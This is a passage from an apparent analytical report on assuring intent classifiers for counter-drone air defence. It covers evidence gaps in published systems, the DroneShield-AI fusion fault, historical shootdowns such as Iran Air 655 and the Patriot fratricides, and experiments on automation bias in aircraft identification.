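Retesting also conflicts with the need to adapt. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that having to assure each update limits how often developers can release updates. A defender who retrains a classifier every week to keep up with new tactics can't collect 3,000 new flights each time. Reusing the old test flights is quicker and can catch newly introduced faults, but those flights contain none of the new tactics, and choosing the version that scores best on them would inflate its score. A practical compromise might be to repeat the old tests after every update, add a small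 set of new staged flights, and give the updated classifier's labels only a minor role until more evidence arrives. This would still slow the defender's adaptation, while an opponent with no approval process could change tactics overnight.

### What published classifiers supply

The evidence in these research papers falls short of what an application for approval would need. This matters to a buyer who is offered a published score as proof that a system is ready, but it is no criticism of the researchers, who weren't applying for approval.

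| Evidence an assessor would want | What published intent classifiers supply |
|---|---|
| Written operating conditions | simulator settings, such as the 500-metre radar range in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, but no ODD for a real site |
| Representative data | mostly simulated flights; real flights in the Cranfield work, with no hostile intent |
| Error rates with a realistic share of hostile flights | results on test sets in which hostile or military intents are common |
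| Enough independent flights | 225 flights from five programs per test in AeroIntent; 15 real flights in Cosuti's test |
| Behaviour outside the ODD | a novelty detector in the Cranfield system, with no published false-alarm rate |
| Tests against opponents who adapt | none |
| A plan for monitoring and retesting | none for intent labels in service |

Some of these gaps would take little work to close. Researchers could reweight their existing results to report false alarms for a realistic mix of traffic. They could also publish results for each flight program separately, so that readers could estimate ρ and the effective sample size. A list of the speeds, altitudes, sensors and manoeuvres in the training data would be a first draft of an ODD. Representative hostile flights and tests against human opponents would take far more work, and would probably require an armed force or a police service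 as a partner.

Bayizere has made the evidence for DroneShield-AI easier to inspect than most, publishing the code, the trained networks and 495 automated tests. Bayizere also compared the simulated harmless flights with 600 real aircraft tracks. An assessor should still trace each figure in the preprint to its source. The abstract reports 96.1 per cent detection accuracy for the combined sensors, but a note added in the second version explains that no combined accuracy can be given, because the radio, sound and camera data were collected separately and don't show the same events.

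The same revision describes a fault that testing each network separately would not have found. Three trained detectors received only background noise, and all three correctly reported that no drone was present. The software that combined their outputs treated their confidence in "no drone" as evidence of a drone and produced a threat score of 0.68 out of 1. That score counted as a critical alert, for which the planned response was to send emergency units. Bayizere corrected the fault, but the alert thresholds are still the original, uncalibrated design values.

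## Can a human operator catch the classifier's errors?

Operators can catch some of a classifier's errors, but accident inquiries and experiments give little reason to rely on this when there are only a few minutes to decide. An operator could easily have caught the false alert in DroneShield-AI by checking the three detectors. An intent label is harder to check, because the operator often has only the track that the classifier used.

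### The case for human review

Human review can be useful even if people read tracks no better than a network does, as long as they make different mistakes. A classifier that receives only a track can't use other information or gather more. An operator may know that a police drone is due at noon or that a pilot has reported radio trouble, and can also wait to see whether the aircraft turns, call it on the radio or ask a neighbouring unit.

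Suppose a classifier mislabels a share e of flights. The operator corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share w of the correct labels. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If an operator corrects 60 per cent of the classifier's errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its correct labels, review cuts a 30 per cent error rate to 15.5 per cent. But it raises a 5 per cent error rate to 6.75 per cent, because there are few errors to correct and many correct labels to spoil. Review therefore helps most when the classifier is poor, as it may be on unfamiliar flights. Even then, the operator will catch few errors if they trust the classifier's labels or lack the information needed to correct them.

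Several shootdowns show how people have judged intent under pressure. None involved a deep-learning intent classifier, so they are evidence only about operators and their equipment.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's AEGIS combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that the recorded data showed a steady climb and only a transponder code of the type civil aircraft use. AEGIS did not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to.

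The crew concluded that an F-14 fighter was attacking. One operator had seen a military code on a separate device and announced a possible F-14. The device was probably picking up a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left it set to the area around the departure airport for almost 90 seconds. Another operator then reported that the aircraft was descending, although that operator's own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the console in front of him. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as a possible cause, in which people convinced of an explanation unconsciously distort new information to fit it.

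The captain held fire as the airliner closed from 20 miles to about 10 while his crew radioed warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The flight was on the airline schedule in the control room, but it had left 27 minutes late. Two crew members on a nearby US ship judged that it was a civilian flight and recalled telling an officer, who did not remember hearing it.

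The inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he received, but that he "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data. When senior officers reviewed the findings, General Crist of Central Command thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive.

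The crew added serious errors to accurate data from AEGIS, so human judgement can make a system's output worse as well as better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the crew as rejecting a correct identification by AEGIS, but the official report doesn't support that, since AEGIS made no such identification.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as coming directly towards the battery. The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire and did not catch the error, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

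The crew made one check, using an identification system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio signal. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the pilots. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of other air traffic.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved it. But if the missile classification had been right, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The contributory factors the board listed included classification criteria that covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*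 (2004) reported that a separate US investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and had not been negligent.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary did not explain the misidentification or specify which procedures the soldiers had violated. Two batteries using the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, so agreement between them may not be independent confirmation.

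Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training never included this information. Crews practised routine drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

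That trust had some basis. US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion, and nine were ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. It accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged, and the board recommended giving operators more control. This supports human review, provided operators have the information, training and time to disagree with the computer.

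### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

Iran's civil accident investigators concluded in their final report of March 2021 that the unit had moved without realigning its equipment with north. The resulting error of about 105 degrees made an airliner leaving Tehran appear on the display as a target approaching from the south-west. The operator took it for a threat and tried to report it, but the message did not reach the command centre. The operator then fired without the required permission, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence found no sign of premeditation, but criticised Iran's account for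 leaving important questions unanswered.

A rule requiring the operator to ask before firing was not enough here, because the operator fired when no answer came. The operator would have had to compare the track with another source, such as civil air traffic control, to discover the mistake, because even careful study of the display would not have revealed it.

### Recent cases

Misidentifications have continued with newer equipment. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. A Navy investigation released in December 2025 found that the ship had trained too little with the rest of its carrier group and that the captain's team had not challenged the mistake forcefully enough.

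At Tower 22, the crew made the opposite error by overlooking a real threat. The laser's operators at Fort Hancock lacked information that the border agency had.

In several of these cases, somebody had the context that would have prevented the mistake, but it didn't reach or persuade the person deciding. Operators can therefore use context the model lacks to catch its errors only if they receive that context and believe it. A direct line to air traffic control might prevent more errors than a second person looking at the same screen.

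### Trusting too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can cause errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, and errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the system raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a classifier may therefore make operators less likely to notice its remaining errors.

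Under-reliance, or *algorithm aversion*, is the opposite tendency, in which people reject advice they have good reason to follow. Frequent false alarms can encourage it. In the earlier example, with about 53 false alarms for every real one, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 98 per cent of the time but would miss every attack the classifier caught. Until the first real alarm, the operator's experience would seem to confirm that the alarms were worthless.

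Operators need to know when the classifier is likely to be wrong. If they are only told to trust it less, they could start rejecting correct classifications as well as wrong ones.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice when identifying aircraft. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Identifying an aircraft is a simpler task than judging its intent.

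After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants received no advice in the control rounds.

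They also scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects it.

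The curve fits that explanation, but it includes changes after both good and bad advice. A low rate could mean that people with the most AI background resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice. A separate analysis partly supports the first reading. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of relevant changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

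### Do trained people do better?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The rates below show how often participants followed wrong advice in the easier rounds, where they could see enough to check the answer. The rates are adjusted for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores.

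| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Agreed minus disagreed that AI is more accurate than people | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but the experiment can't show that military training was the reason. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets took part three years after the public, when AI tools were much more common. The result also may not apply to experienced air-defence operators, because the cadets were future officers answering a survey, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

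Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. If about half of the advice was correct, people would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That rate is so high that the count seems to include trials in which the advice confirmed a person's first answer and there was nothing to change. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people ignore a useful correction.

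The experiment did not cover errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also could not reproduce the effect of months of false alarms, because there were only ten aircraft per person.

### What displays and training changed

These experiments came closest to displaying uncertainty when they told participants how well the adviser had been tested. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested made people about 2 percentage points more likely to change their answer, though people with below-average trust in AI mostly ignored the description. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested, but the description made little difference to the comparison group.

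The description here was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so although paying attention to test results is generally sensible, it could make people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. A probability shown beside an intent label could have the same effect when a flight is unfamiliar, since calibration often fails on such flights.

Skill at the task also affected how people used the advice. In the nine-country survey, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after about 20 per cent of recommendations from a well-tested AI and 16 per cent of those from one still in testing. People with low scores changed theirs at about the same rate for both AIs. This suggests that operators should practise judging tracks without the classifier, although the survey did not test such training directly.

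The inquiries led to proposals for better displays and harder training. The large screens on the Vincennes could not show altitude, so officers had to read it on a smaller display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that investigators recommended reconsidering this design, and that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give operators psychological tests. For Patriot crews, Hawley quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". These proposals address known failures, but they are not experimental evidence that crews would make fewer mistakes.

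In both experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it. On a real console, the label might appear together with the track, so operators would see it before forming their own judgement. Hiding the label for a few seconds could give them time to form one, but would shorten the warning time. Testing this with experienced crews would require flights with known purposes and a classifier that makes realistic errors, and the test would have to count missed attacks as well as false alarms.
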